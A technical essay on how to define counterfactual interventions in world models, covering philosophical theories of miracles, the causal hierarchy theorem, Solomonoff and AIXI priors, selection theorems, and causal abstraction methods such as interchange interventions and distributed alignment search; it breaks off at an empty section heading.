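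David Lewis allowed the laws to be violated. He held that a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the "if" clause is true. In judging similarity, it matters most to avoid big, widespread violations of law, and next to maximise the region that matches our world perfectly. The most similar world is then one that matches ours until just before you would have blinked, when a "small miracle" occurs, such as a few extra neurons firing. The laws hold from then on. In a cellular automaton, replacing one cell's equation is a small miracle in this sense.

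Lewis wanted it to follow from his standards of similarity, which treat past and future alike, that the past stays fixed, rather than having to assume it. In the shifting row this doesn't follow, because keeping the past and keeping the future each break the rule at one cell and preserve half of the diagonal. Lewis thought our world was different because events leave so many traces. If someone cracks an egg into a pan, there is soon a cooked egg, a memory of cracking it, and perhaps a video. Removing the event but keeping the later world exactly as it is would take a very big miracle, because all of these traces would have to appear without the egg being cracked.

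Elga shows in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that a tiny miracle is enough to give the world a very different past. Suppose we start with the world five minutes after an egg was cracked into a hot pan and run the laws backward. The egg uncooks, and vibrations in the pan and the air converge on it and throw it back up into its shell. This depends on the precise motion of a vast number of molecules. If we shift a few molecules in the pan before running the laws backward, they knock their neighbours off course, the disturbance spreads, and the vibrations never converge. The egg stays in the pan, and as we go further back in time, it cools and then becomes a puddle of rotten slime.

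In the usual direction of time, slime in this world unrots into a fresh cooked egg that nobody cracked, and false memories and a false video form by similar coincidences. A small miracle then makes this world match ours perfectly from that point on. By Lewis's standards, it is as similar to ours as the world in which the egg stays in the fridge.

This objection defeats Lewis's explanation of why the past stays fixed, but we can still hold the past fixed by stipulation. Someone who edits a cell and runs the automaton forward does this, because they have chosen to compute the edit's effects only on later states.

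We also have to limit the miracle to the edited cell. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu et al., 2025) defines a small miracle as a minimal change to a list of causal rules. In the paper's example, pressing key 3 makes a video game character jump, but nobody has pressed a key. If someone had pressed key 3, the character might have jumped, but it is false that it *would* have, because the closest alternatives include one where the rule holds and the character jumps, and another where the rule is dropped and the character stays where it is, which changes fewer facts. We can conclude that the character would have jumped only if we add that the rule stays in force. In an automaton, the same freedom would let us kill a cell and then suspend the rule around it so that nothing else changed. The do-operator prevents this by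 replacing only the edited cell's equation.

### Keeping the laws

Dorr evaluates counterfactuals by keeping the laws fixed and letting the past differ. One of his arguments concerns Frank, a philosopher who has spent his career defending a law that is in fact true. Suppose any departure from actual history requires a miracle. Then if someone had given Frank a glass of water, the law would have been false and he would have spent his career defending a mistake, which is hard to believe.

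Dorr argues that a different past would not undermine ordinary claims such as "if John had forgotten breakfast, it would have been the first time in months", because the past would have differed only in microscopic ways. Deterministic physical theories are also continuous, so a world that starts in a state close enough to ours will stay as close as we like for any finite time. Many systems are also chaotic, so tiny differences quickly grow into large ones. For each number on a roulette wheel, there are lawful worlds that look just like ours until the wheel spins and where the ball lands on that number. Similarly, there are lawful worlds that look just like ours until your neurons fire a little differently and you blink.

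The method has trouble with events that have a long, visible history. Dorr considers the claim that if a big comet had hit Washington yesterday afternoon, the United States would have been left without a president. No lawful world resembles ours until yesterday and then has a comet strike, because the comet would have been on a very different path for weeks or years. Astronomers would have seen it, so the city might have been empty and the claim might be false.

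Dorr replies first that the claim may be false, and second that we can keep the history of the Earth fixed, because in some lawful worlds freak movements of air deflect the comet's light whenever an astronomer looks. The second reply preserves the ordinary judgment, but it replaces a small miracle with a long run of lawful coincidences that are just as hard to believe. Dorr's view also implies that the initial state of the universe depends on whether you blink. Gallow points out in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* that the claim that a different choice wouldn't have changed the initial conditions seems just as true as the claim that it wouldn't have broken any laws.

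Dorr's argument from continuity doesn't carry over directly to an automaton. A cell is either alive or dead, so no change to it can be arbitrarily small. At best, a difference of one cell in a trillion might count as negligible. In the shifting row, the altered past differs by one cell at each tick, which is a mild change. In the row of 1s, it differs by more and more cells, because the rule doesn't allow an isolated 0.

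Holguín and Teitel, in *On the plurality of counterfactuals*, argue that both sides of the debate over miracles ignore how much the meaning of counterfactuals depends on context. If so, neither side has the only correct reading. For a world model, this suggests stating whether an edit preserves the past or the rule, since "if this cell had been dead" doesn't specify which.

### Replacing similarity with probability

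David Albert and Barry Loewer explain why the past seems fixed using statistical mechanics, the theory that accounts for heat and similar large-scale behaviour by the motion of particles. Loewer's *Counterfactuals and the second law* adds two assumptions to the deterministic laws. The first, the Past Hypothesis, is that the universe began in a particular state of very low entropy (roughly, a highly ordered one). The second is that all detailed initial states compatible with this beginning are equally probable. Together, the laws and these assumptions give a probability to every claim about history.

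Let M(t) be the macrostate at time t, which includes large-scale facts such as temperatures and densities but not the position of each particle. Let D(t) be a decision, which Loewer takes to be an event in the brain too small to show up in the macrostate. Then "if I made decision D at t, the probability of B would be x" is true if

P(B | M(t) & D(t)) = x.

So "if I were to bet on heads, my chance of winning would be 0.5" is true if histories where I win have half of the probability, given the present macrostate and that decision. The macrostate contains many records of the past, such as footprints and photographs, but no similar records of the future. Changing the decision D therefore barely changes the probabilities of past large-scale events but can greatly change those of future ones.

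Elga's world is no problem for this account, since it begins with high entropy and so violates the Past Hypothesis. Loewer considers repairing Lewis's theory by counting the Past Hypothesis as a law, but doubts that this would be enough. There may be a few freak histories that begin in the right way but in which an event leaves no traces, so that a tiny miracle could rejoin them to ours. Even one such history would be as similar to our world as Lewis's preferred candidate. In a theory based on probability, such improbable histories hardly count.

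The account gives the wrong result for past events that left no traces. Suppose that Atlantis sank without leaving any mark on the present macrostate. Given that macrostate, it is very unlikely that Atlantis ever sank, whatever anyone decides now. So the account implies that if you were to lift a finger, Atlantis would very probably never have sunk, although it did. Loewer replies that lifting a finger doesn't *change* the probability, so it gives you no power over Atlantis. This answers the worry about control, but the account still implies a counterfactual that should be false. In Life the problem would be common, because a lone live cell vanishes without a trace at the next tick.

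*The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* (Fernandes) avoids this problem by also conditioning on the past. To evaluate "if A, then C", we rewind to the branchpoint, which is the latest time at which A and not-A were both reasonably probable, ideally about 0.5 each. The probability of C is then P(C | A & Prior), where Prior is the full large-scale history up to and including the branchpoint. The sinking of Atlantis is part of Prior, so it stays fixed.

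The proposal deliberately allows the recent past to change. Suppose your friend Clare met you at a café, and you ask what would have happened if she hadn't come. The branchpoint is some time before the meeting, when a mishap could easily have delayed her. Given that she doesn't arrive, a mishap is likely, and so is a text message from her explaining it. Lewis's method gives a different answer if the miracle comes late enough. In that case, Clare is almost at the door when something makes her swerve past it, so she has no mishap to text you about.

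This has a serious drawback as a definition of intervention. The reasoning goes from an effect, Clare's absence, to its probable cause, so we can't use it to work out what would happen if someone simply kept her away. Fernandes accepts this and argues that we need separate relations for reasoning about evidence and about control, and that Lewis's followers went wrong by expecting one relation to do both.

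To apply either probabilistic account to an automaton, someone would have to choose a coarser description of the grid and a probability distribution over its starting states. If we know the full grid at any tick, each later event has a probability of 0 or 1, so an event that didn't happen has no branchpoint. Loewer acknowledges that his account depends on the particular laws of our world.

### Making the edit from inside

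So far, the edits have come from outside the grid. We can also ask whether machinery inside the grid could make them. Such an edit would follow the automaton's rules, much as an experimenter's actions follow the laws of physics.

*A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (Aaronson, 2014) describes a precise version of this question, which Dominik Janzing posed in 2010. An automaton is physically universal if, for any finite region and any transformation of its contents, we can set up the cells outside the region so that the rule eventually carries out the transformation. For example, the transformation could swap every 0 and 1 in a 1000×1000 square.

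This is a stronger requirement than being able to run any computation. Life can run any computation but is not physically universal. Suppose the square's only live cell is deep inside it. That cell dies at the next tick, before any signal from outside could reach it. The square is then the same as if it had started empty, so no machine can treat the two cases differently. Garden of Eden states are another limit, because Life has finite patterns that can never arise under its rule. An outside editor could write these patterns onto the grid, but no machine within it could build them.

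Reversibility isn't enough either. If a reversible automaton allowed impenetrable walls, a particle could bounce around in a sealed box, and nothing outside could detect or move it.

Luke Schaeffer, then a doctoral student in Aaronson's group, constructed the first cellular automaton proved to be physically universal. Particles move diagonally across a grid and interact only when three of them meet in a 2×2 square. The rule is reversible and conserves the number of particles. Any finite set of particles soon separates into four clouds that move apart in the four diagonal directions. The clouds carry all the information about the original pattern, so machinery outside can intercept them, decode them into bits, apply any logical circuit to the bits, and send new clouds back to form the desired pattern. However, a finite number of particles can't compute forever, because they always drift apart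 eventually.

Such a machine edits its target without a miracle, but it introduces other differences from the actual history. It has to be on the grid from the start, it takes time to work, and the particles it is made of remain afterward. The do-operator, by contrast, changes one cell at one tick, and every other difference is an effect of that change.

With either kind of edit, we still don't know which cells to change when the question is about a computation. Life can run any program, but Aaronson notes that a single bit of the computation may take thousands or millions of cells. Suppose a grid contains a computer, and we ask what would have happened if its program had output 1 instead of 0. The causal graph has a node for every cell at every tick but doesn't mark where the computer ends or which cells store the output. If a second computer on the grid runs the same program with a different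 layout, nothing in the graph shows that the two are related. To answer the question, we would need to define "subprogram" purely in terms of cells, in a way that picks out the programs running on computers inside the grid.

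## How far predictions determine counterfactuals

Changing a cell in an automaton has a clear meaning because we know the automaton's rule. When we infer a world model from observations, we know only that its predictions match what we have seen. The copying programs show that a model can predict every observation correctly without capturing what causes what, and a theorem about causal models shows that this is almost always possible.

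### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues sort questions about a structural causal model into three layers. Layer 1 covers the probabilities of observations, such as P(Y=1 | X=1). Layer 2 adds the probabilities of outcomes under an intervention, such as P(Y=1 | do(X=1)). Layer 3 adds joint probabilities across different interventions on the same case, such as the probability that a patient would recover with a treatment and die without it. Counterfactuals about past cases belong to layer 3 because they combine what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

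For a given model M, a higher layer *collapses* to a lower one if every model that has the same variables as M and agrees with M on the lower layer also agrees with M on the higher one. If layer 2 collapsed to layer 1, we could work out every causal effect from observations alone. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the models in which any collapse occurs have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being one of them.

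An example from Bareinboim and colleagues involves two fair coins, which decide whether a patient receives a treatment and whether they recover. Here are three ways this could work:

- **No effect:** Patients receive the treatment if coin 1 lands heads, and recover if coin 2 lands heads.
- **Hidden benefit:** Patients receive the treatment if the coins match, and recover if coin 1 lands heads. The treatment would also save patients with tails on coin 1 and heads on coin 2, but they never receive it.
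- **Opposite effects:** Patients receive the treatment if coin 1 lands heads. If coin 2 lands heads, they recover only with the treatment, and if it lands tails, they recover only without it.

In all three models, each combination of treatment and outcome has probability 1/4, so observation can't distinguish them.

| Model | Recovery among treated patients | Recovery if everyone is treated | Would a patient who died after treatment have recovered without it? |
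|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 1/2 | 1/2 | No |
| Hidden benefit | 1/2 | 3/4 | No |
| Opposite effects | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes |

A randomised trial would reveal the hidden benefit. But no trial could distinguish "no effect" from "opposite effects", since both models have a 50% recovery rate with or without the treatment.

The proof of the theorem constructs such rivals systematically. If some variables in a model are correlated, we can build a second model with the same observations in which a single hidden variable determines all the others, which don't affect each other. If no variables are correlated, we can add an effect that doesn't show up in the observations, like the hidden benefit. Layer 2 therefore never collapses to layer 1. We can usually change the counterfactuals without changing the results of any experiment by picking two settings of the noise under which some variable would respond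 differently, and swapping the responses with a small probability. One exception is a model that flips a coin for X and copies it to Y, because any model that matches its observations and interventions also matches its counterfactuals.

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves that, even with unlimited data from every possible experiment, no statistical test can verify an assumption strong enough to let us infer all counterfactuals from experiments. Knowing the order of the variables in time doesn't help. Fully deterministic models are an exception, because each intervention has only one possible outcome and there is no noise to infer.

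Describing the system more coarsely does not help either. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) contains a version of the theorem for high-level models of a low-level system, in which agreement on one layer almost never guarantees agreement on the next.

None of this rules out causal inference. It means that we need some assumption beyond the data, such as a partly known causal graph.

### Equal-output programs in Solomonoff induction

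Observations don't determine the effects of interventions, even in deterministic models. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies finite, deterministic models that share a history but respond differently to interventions. The programs in Solomonoff induction can differ in the same way.

Suppose programs p and q, which are 100 and 103 bits long, produce the same output forever. Solomonoff's prior gives p eight times the weight of q. Every new observation rules out both or neither, so the ratio is still 8 to 1 after a million observations.

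Suppose we clamp a variable in each program, and Y is then 1 in p and 0 in q. If these are the only programs left, the probability of Y=1 under the intervention is 8/9, no matter how much more data arrives. The bound on the method's total prediction error doesn't apply to interventions, because no observation is evidence about whether p or q has the right internal structure.

The 8/9 also depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure program lengths. Switching to another machine changes each length by at most a constant, and for predictions the data eventually outweigh the difference. But if the other machine makes p 103 bits long and q 100, the answer to our question becomes 1/9, and more data won't change that either.

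Averaging over probability distributions instead of programs doesn't solve the problem. A distribution has no lines of code or tape cells to change, so the intervention is undefined.

A preference for short programs can count heavily against those with the right causal structure. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes a worst case, a family of models for which a description of constant length is enough to answer every observational question, but answering the interventional questions takes on the order of n² bits. If a program that encodes all these answers is cn² bits longer than a bare predictor with the same output, its prior weight is only 2^(−cn²) times the predictor's.

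### Treating actions as inputs

AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, avoids part of this problem. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and output its observations and rewards. The weight of a sequence of observations and rewards e₁…eₘ, given actions a₁…aₘ, is

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over programs q for which q(a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ.

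AIXI predicts what an action would lead to by feeding it to every program that fits the history so far. The input channel already marks out the action, so nobody has to find it on a tape or decide how to edit it. The action also works as an intervention rather than as evidence, because the programs don't model why the agent acts. For example, AIXI doesn't infer from picking up an umbrella that it is raining. If two programs respond identically to every possible sequence of actions, they give the same predictions about what any action would lead to, however different they are inside.

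The data may not determine the effects of an action the agent has never tried. Two programs can agree on everything the agent has seen but disagree about what happens if it presses a button it has never pressed. Pressing the button would show what it does, but until then the prediction depends on the prior.

Interventions on anything other than the agent's actions are undefined. To work out what the agent would have seen if a storm had missed the city, or if someone had sent a different message, we have to change something inside the programs. Programs whose responses match for every action can give different answers to these questions.

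Counterfactuals about the agent's own past actions have answers, but sometimes only the prior favors one answer over another. Suppose the agent chooses whether to treat each patient, and consider the "no effect" and "opposite effects" models. AIXI's programs are deterministic, so each must contain the results of the coin flips as a list of bits. For any record of treatments and outcomes, each model has exactly one list that fits. Every new patient adds one bit to each program, so their relative weight never changes. The models give different answers about whether a treated patient who died would have lived without the treatment, and further treatments cannot show which answer is right.

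### Inferring causes from description length

Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, try to recover causal structure by adding an assumption about descriptions. They use Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string x. The information that two strings share is the number of bits we save by describing them together:

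I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y), up to a constant.

If two strings share a lot of information, then one influenced the other or they have a common cause. Suppose two people each write down the same 1,000 binary digits. It seems obvious that they communicated, unless the digits are those of π. A short program generates the digits of π, so the strings share little information and the two people could have chosen them independently.

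Under the algorithmic Markov condition, once we know the shortest description of a string's direct causes, the string shares no further information with anything that isn't one of its effects. Equivalently, if we add up the lengths of the shortest descriptions of each string given its direct causes, we get the length of the shortest description of all the strings together. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that the condition holds if a short program computes each string from its direct causes and an independent input.

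The condition can detect a link between two strings but not its direction, because describing x and then y given x takes as many bits, up to a constant, as describing y and then x given y.

To find the direction between two random variables, they add a stronger postulate, that the distribution of the cause shares no information with the mechanism that produces the effect. Suppose X is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y follows a bell curve with mean μ + λX and standard deviation σ. If X causes Y, the distribution of the cause is a fair coin, which shares nothing with the mechanism. If Y causes X, the distribution of the cause has two humps, and describing it requires μ, λ and σ. The mechanism would be

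P(X=1 | Y=y) = ½(1 + tanh(λ(y − μ)/σ²)),

which also requires μ and λ/σ². The mechanism would have to be tuned to the humps, so the postulate rejects this direction. If we chose the mechanism's parameters independently, the result would no longer be two bell curves.

This doesn't follow from a preference for short programs. A program that generates Y first and then X can store μ, λ and σ once and use them in both steps, so it needs only a constant number of bits more than a program that starts with X. Solomonoff's prior therefore barely penalises the program that starts with Y, but the postulate forbids this sharing and so rules the program out.

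Once the postulate has selected a graph, we can intervene on any variable in it as in an ordinary causal model. But somebody has to supply the variables, no program can compute K in general, and the postulate doesn't always select a graph. In the copying programs, each direction consists of a fair coin and a copying rule, so the postulate selects neither. The postulate can also mislead us if one designer tuned both the source and the mechanism. Janzing and Schölkopf would treat that tuning as a further causal link.

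### Variables as functions of independent factors

*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) starts from the set of possible outcomes of the whole system and treats every function of the outcome as a variable, so it doesn't require a fixed list of variables. This suits world models in which a low-level state determines high-level variables, as the energies of a gas's particles determine its temperature.

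Causal graphs handle such cases badly. Let Y be the average of many particles' energies and Z a noisy measurement of Y. Knowing the individual energies doesn't help us predict Z if we already know Y, and knowing Y doesn't help if we already know all the energies. No causal graph can represent both facts through its structure while also showing that Z depends on the energies.

In a factored space, each outcome combines one value from each of several factors, which act as independent sources of randomness. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. One variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories don't overlap.

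Suppose the factors are two coins, and a variable M records whether they match. If both coins are fair, coin 1 is statistically independent of M, but this independence disappears if coin 2 is even slightly biased. The history of coin 1 is part of the history of M, so coin 1 comes before M and the two variables aren't structurally independent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under every distribution that keeps the factors independent. The theorem also covers independence given a third variable.

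We can therefore use patterns of independence as evidence about which variable comes first, but the data don't determine the factors. Every distribution has a trivial model with a single factor, and may have many other models. In the trivial model, all variables that can vary have the same history, so none comes strictly before another.

The theorem also doesn't cover interventions. It concerns independence, and an order among variables doesn't tell us how to set one of them. In the coin example, we could make M true by turning over either coin.

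### What capable agents must encode

An agent's behaviour can reveal more about its world model than its predictions do. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision to maximise a utility function. Someone then intervenes on the environment and tells the agent what has changed, and the agent must choose well without further training. A doctor faces this problem when moving to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment.

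The theorem covers local interventions, which change a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables. Examples are setting it to a constant, adding 2 to it, or swapping true and false. The theorem also covers random choices among these interventions. For almost all decision problems of this kind, the optimal decisions under all such changes determine the causal graph and probabilities of every variable that influences the utility.

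The proof uses the lotteries to extract this information. Suppose one intervention occurs with probability q and another with probability 1−q. As we vary q, the best decision may switch. At the value of q where it switches, two decisions have equal expected utility, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. Enough of these equations determine the model. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may omit weak causal links.

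This is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem because decisions under interventions contain layer 2 information, which an agent can't get from observations alone without further assumptions. In Richens and Everitt's example, a classifier that has seen unlimited pairs of features and labels would still need to know whether the labels cause the features or the reverse to adapt to every change in either. So Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't show that a good enough *predictor* must contain the right causal structure.

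The theorem doesn't cover variables that don't influence the utility. Its proof also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the environment variables on which the utility depends, which excludes most actions with consequences. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this restriction. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, where "mediation" means that the decision affects the utility through the environment.

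Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see all of them, and it can reach any state from any other. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1−δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

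√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))).

For P = 1/2 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.075 when n is 101, and about 0.0075 when n is 10,001.

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it pursues. For example, one goal might require a transition to happen at most k times in n attempts, and the other might require it to happen more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches goals indicates the probability it assigns to the transition. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered accurate transition probabilities even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The method can't work for agents whose goals concern only the next state, because Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal choices by such an agent may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

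This theorem covers only interventions that are the agent's own actions, as with AIXI. Suppose each state has two variables, X and Y, and X affects Y within one time step. The transition probabilities almost always also fit the opposite direction, so an agent can act optimally for every goal without knowing which direction is right. Adapting to changes in the environment therefore requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

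The assumption that the agent sees the full state is a serious limitation for real systems. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses this limitation. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) contains further "selection theorems", which show what an agent must have learned if it performs well enough.

Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also doesn't show which parts of a network represent which variables, so anyone who wants to change one of those variables inside the network still has to find it.

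## When a low-level change counts as a high-level intervention

To find a variable inside a network, we need to test whether changing certain activations amounts to setting that variable. Similarly, for a tape or a grid, we need to test whether rewriting some cells amounts to changing a message. Causal abstraction provides such a test. We write down a small causal model of the high-level variables, choose an abstraction map from low-level states to values of those variables, and check whether interventions at the two levels have matching effects.

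### The consistency condition

Call the low-level model L, the high-level model H and the abstraction map τ. A second map, ω, pairs each low-level intervention i in some chosen set with a high-level intervention ω(i). Let Run(L, i) be the state we get by making intervention i in L and running it. Then H is an abstraction of L if, for every i in the set,

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)).

If we edit the low-level model, run it and translate the result, we must get the same high-level values as when we translate the edit and run the high-level model.

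*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard, illustrates this with a task about matching pairs. The inputs A1, A2, A3 and A4 are each 0 or 1. The correct output is 1 if the pairs (A1, A2) and (A3, A4) both match or neither does, and 0 otherwise. The high-level model first sets B1 to 1 if A1=A2 and B2 to 1 if A3=A4, then sets the output C to 1 if B1=B2.

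Here are two low-level circuits that give the correct output for all 16 inputs:

- **Circuit 1**, a simplified version of a small neural network in the paper, has four wires. P1 is 1 if A1 > A2, P2 is 1 if A2 > A1, and Q1 and Q2 do the same for A3 and A4. The output is 1 if P1+P2 = Q1+Q2. The abstraction map sets B1 to 1 if P1 and P2 are both 0, and to 0 if exactly one of them is 1. It gets B2 from Q1 and Q2 in the same way.
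- **Circuit 2** has two wires. D1 is 1 if A1=A2. D2 is the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from the four inputs, and the output is a copy of D2. The obvious map takes D1 to be B1.

Suppose all four inputs are 1, so the output is 1, and we set B1 to 0.

| Model | Change | Output |
|---|---|---|
| High-level model | B1=0 | 0 |
| Circuit 1 | P1=1, P2=0 | 0 |
| Circuit 2 | D1=0 | 1 |

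Circuit 1 passes this check for every input. Circuit 2 fails because nothing in the circuit reads D1, even though D1 always has the value that B1 should have.

Circuit 2 does satisfy the condition under a less direct map, in which B1 is D1, and B2 is 1 if D1=D2 and 0 otherwise. When all inputs are 1, setting B1 to 0 while leaving B2 at 1 means setting both D1 and D2 to 0, which makes the output 0, as required. If A3 and A4 had differed, we would have had to set D2 to 1 instead. So the intervention gives D2 a new function rather than a constant value. Geiger, Harding and Icard call this kind of recoding a translation, and much of the debate about causal abstraction is about which translations to allow.

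### From exact transformations to neural networks

The consistency condition, which Rubenstein and colleagues introduced in 2017 as "exact transformation", is very general. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under all matching interventions even when we don't know where each high-level variable is in the low-level model.

In 2019, Beckers and Halpern defined a narrower notion, constructive abstraction, which does give each high-level variable a location. Each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, and its value depends only on that group. The groups don't overlap, and some low-level variables may belong to none of them. Circuit 1 has such a grouping, but circuit 2 doesn't, because B2 depends on D1 and D2 together.

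Beckers and Halpern also gave a rule for when a low-level edit counts as a particular high-level intervention. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) restates it for neural networks. Fixing some low-level variables leaves a set of possible low-level states, and we translate each of these into a high-level state. The edit counts as setting B1 to 0 if the resulting set contains exactly the high-level states in which B1 is 0. An edit that also forces B2 to be 1 doesn't count, because the states with B2=0 are missing.

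This rule avoids the circularity that Jørgensen and colleagues found in defining an intervention by its effects. Whether an edit counts as setting B1 depends only on the map, which someone still has to supply. The edit's effects matter afterwards, when we check the consistency condition, which the high-level model can fail.

Geiger and colleagues began applying these ideas to neural networks in 2021. They first looked for groups of neurons that matched high-level variables, and later allowed a translation before the grouping.

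### Swapping values between runs

To test a network with an interchange intervention, we run it on a "source" input, record some of its activations, and write them into a run on a "base" input. We also run the high-level model on the base input, with the corresponding variable set to the value it has under the source input. The network's output should then match the high-level model's. Interpretability researchers often call the low-level half of this procedure activation patching.

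In circuit 1, for example, the base input could be 1, 1, 1, 1 and the source input 1, 0, 1, 1. Copying P1 and P2 from the source gives P1=1 and P2=0, which is the edit in the table. Copying from a source run keeps us from setting values that the circuit never produces. If we set P1 and P2 both to 1, their sum would be 2 and the output would be 0 whatever A3 and A4 were. The first pair would then act as neither a match nor a mismatch. However, normal borrowed values may still combine with the rest of the base run in a way that no input produces.

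Networks rarely keep one variable in one neuron. Suppose two neurons store the variables u and v as n₁ = u − v and n₂ = u + v. If u = 3 and v = 1, then n₁ is 2 and n₂ is 4. To change u to 5 and leave v alone, we have to set n₁ to 4 and n₂ to 6. If we raise only n₁, to 4, u becomes 4 and v becomes 0. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, u and v each get their own axis, apart from a change of scale.

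Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns such a rotation. Let h be the list of activations in one layer and R a matrix that rotates it. A swap then works as follows:

1. Compute R·h for the base and source inputs.
2. Replace k of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's.
3. Rotate back by multiplying by R⁻¹, and let the network continue from there.

Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only R, so that the output after each swap matches the high-level model's prediction. A variant called Boundless DAS also learns k. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that patching individual neurons is often the special case in which the transformation leaves its input unchanged.

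The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) defines as the fraction of cases in which the network's output after the intervention matches the high-level prediction.

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network that had learned a version of the matching-pairs task. No direct grouping of neurons fitted the high-level model, but rotating a hidden layer revealed the model's structure in the network.

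The test can also give a clear negative result. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carry digit in addition. Swapping the carry between two problems should have changed exactly one digit of the answer. On 64 held-out pairs, the predicted answer appeared 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another, although the learned regions took up about half of the layer's 4,096 dimensions. This is evidence against a carry that a rotation can isolate at the places searched, but the model might encode it in some other way.

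An average score can hide that a high-level model fits some inputs well and others badly. To separate these two groups, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) presents a method that tests every pair of inputs and links two inputs if swapping works in both directions. Clusters of linked inputs show where the high-level model holds.

### Many low-level states for one high-level value

"Set B1 to 0" is ambiguous in circuit 1 because we can do it by setting either P1 or P2 to 1. The choice makes no difference here, since the output depends only on the sum of P1 and P2, but it can matter for a command like "set the message to no".

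The consistency condition requires all low-level edits that ω maps to the same high-level intervention to have the same high-level result. Suppose a polite "no" leads the reader to write back and a rude "no" doesn't. Then a model whose only variables are the message (yes or no) and the reply is not an exact abstraction. We could add a variable for tone or restrict ω to polite messages. Otherwise, we need a rule for choosing among the low-level states.

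Pearl examines what such a rule involves in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*. The do-operator can set X to a single value, such as x₂ or x₃, but do(X = x₂ or x₃) is undefined because the model must have a unique solution after an equation is replaced. For example, the instruction "Paint the wall either green or purple" doesn't specify which colour to use.

David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals suggests a way to fill the gap, called imaging. When we suppose that A is true, each possible world in which A is false passes its probability to the closest worlds in which A is true. If S_A(w′) is the set of A-worlds closest to w′, the new probability of a world w is

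P(w\A) = Σ P(w′) · P(w | S_A(w′)), summed over all worlds w′.

A world where A is already true keeps its probability, since it is the closest world to itself. Conditioning instead pools the probability of all the worlds where A is false and shares it among all the remaining ones.

Pearl shows that imaging gives the same results as the do-operator for ordinary interventions if we make two assumptions. Worlds with the same past are equally close, and equally close worlds share the transferred probability in proportion to what they had before. Unlike the do-operator, imaging also gives an answer for "x₂ or x₃". Given a past z, it chooses x₂ with probability

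P(x₂ | z) / (P(x₂ | z) + P(x₃ | z)).

This is equivalent to having an agent look at z and then pick x₂ or x₃ in the ratio in which they normally occur. The instruction did not specify the agent's policy, and Pearl uses a story about taxi drivers to show how much can depend on that policy.

A town has three restaurants. When taxi drivers choose the restaurant, they take customers to restaurant 1 with probability 0.8, and to restaurants 2 and 3 with probability 0.1 each. After a terrible meal at restaurant 1, a customer wonders what would have happened if they had asked for either of the other two. With only this information, imaging gives restaurants 2 and 3 a probability of 0.5 each.

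But suppose restaurant 3 pays 10% of drivers to take every customer there. The other 90% choose restaurant 1 eight times out of nine and restaurant 2 otherwise. The overall probabilities are still 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the customer rules out restaurant 1, however, the paid drivers still go to restaurant 3 and all the others go to restaurant 2, so the probability of restaurant 2 rises to 0.9.

If the food is good with probability 0.9 at restaurant 2 and 0.2 at restaurant 3, the customer's chance of a good meal is 0.55 on the first calculation and 0.83 on the second. Without a policy for the drivers, a structural causal model can only place this chance between 0.2 and 0.9. But the result of an ordinary intervention such as "take me to restaurant 2" doesn't depend on which story about the drivers is true.

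The command "set the message to no" is a disjunction over all low-level states that contain a "no". Imaging would choose among them according to how often the world model produces each one after the same past. An interchange intervention copies one from another run. We could also choose the state that differs from the actual one in the fewest bits. If the message's reader responds to tone, these rules can give different answers, and the abstraction map doesn't determine which rule to use. We can add a rule as an explicit assumption or report the range of answers that the different states give.

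### The triviality problem

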